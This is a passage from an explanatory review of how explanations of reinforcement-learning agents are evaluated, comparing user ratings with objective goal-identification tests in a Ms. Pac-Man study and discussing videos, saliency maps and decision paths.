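In January 2025, before the Ms. Pac-Man study appeared, Gyevnar and Towers described the problems with relying on ratings alone. Ratings can depend on who answers and how the researcher words the question, which makes them hard to reproduce. They also don't test whether an explanation serves its purpose. An engineer looking for a fault and a person working alongside a robot need different things, and a general question about satisfaction doesn't measure whether the explanation meets either need.

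A study can test how well engineers predict an agent's next action, its overall goal or an intermediate goal, such as crossing a bridge. Predictions of intermediate goals are harder to score because there is no agreed way to establish an agent's true intermediate goal. For people who work with an agent, a study can measure how much the person and the agent achieve together, or how often they get in each other's way. The time people take is easy to record but varies for many reasons.

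Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings, since people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike. Ratings are also needed to detect false confidence, which can leave people worse off than no explanation would. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, when the explanations were videos, 57% of confident answers were right, compared with 38% of unconfident ones. When the explanation was the next action, confident answers were no more likely to be right than unconfident ones. A test without ratings would have missed this difference, which matters if people act only when they feel sure.

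Objective tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on the task. SARFA maps helped chess players solve more puzzles but did not help people identify a goal in Ms. Pac-Man. Neither score measures how well the maps help a viewer understand why an agent made one particular move.

### A goal is not a reason for one move

Identifying an agent's goal is a different task from understanding one of its decisions, and probably a harder one for most of the methods in the earlier sections. If Ms. Pac-Man turns left at a junction, "It wants to survive" is part of the reason, but a viewer may also want to know which ghost it was avoiding and whether it would have gone right if that ghost had been farther away. Someone could identify the goal without knowing either, or understand the move perfectly and still not know what the agent would do next.

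This test puts explanations of a single action at a disadvantage. On nine of the 20 screens, agents with different goals had the same best action, so no reader could have used the sentence explaining that action to tell those agents apart. The two explanations that cover a longer period had an advantage, and the researchers had invented both. This makes the comparison less neutral than one by outsiders would be, though it doesn't invalidate the scores.

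Some other evidence suggests that a longer view helps people see what an agent is trying to do. In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021), participants rated explanations that covered many steps as clearer about an agent's goals than explanations of single steps. But these were ratings, so they have the weakness described above.

The video also explains less than you would expect from its score, because it shows more of the agent's behavior and leaves the viewer to work out the reasons. Ordinary footage of the agent playing might have worked just as well, but the study did not compare the two. If someone asks why the car changed lanes, a clip of it changing lanes last week may show them how it tends to drive, but not why it changed lanes this time.

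None of the four explanations was a diagram of a decision path, a set of reward bars or an altered screen. Huber and colleagues also tested altered screens on Ms. Pac-Man agents, but they scored the answers differently, so their results can't go in the same table. Septon and colleagues studied reward bars and important moments. Towers puts the best accuracy in that study at around 60%, compared with 33% for guessing, though the task favored the bars.

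A decision path might help people identify an agent's goal better than the sentence naming the next action, though both explain only one move. A path that tests whether a blue ghost is close suggests an agent that hunts ghosts, while one that tests only the distance to the nearest dangerous ghost suggests an agent whose goal is to survive or to be caught. In the rescue game, a language model could usually recognize an agent's strategy from such conditions. Nobody has tested whether people can do the same from a drawn path. The path would also need named features, which agents that learn from pixels don't have.
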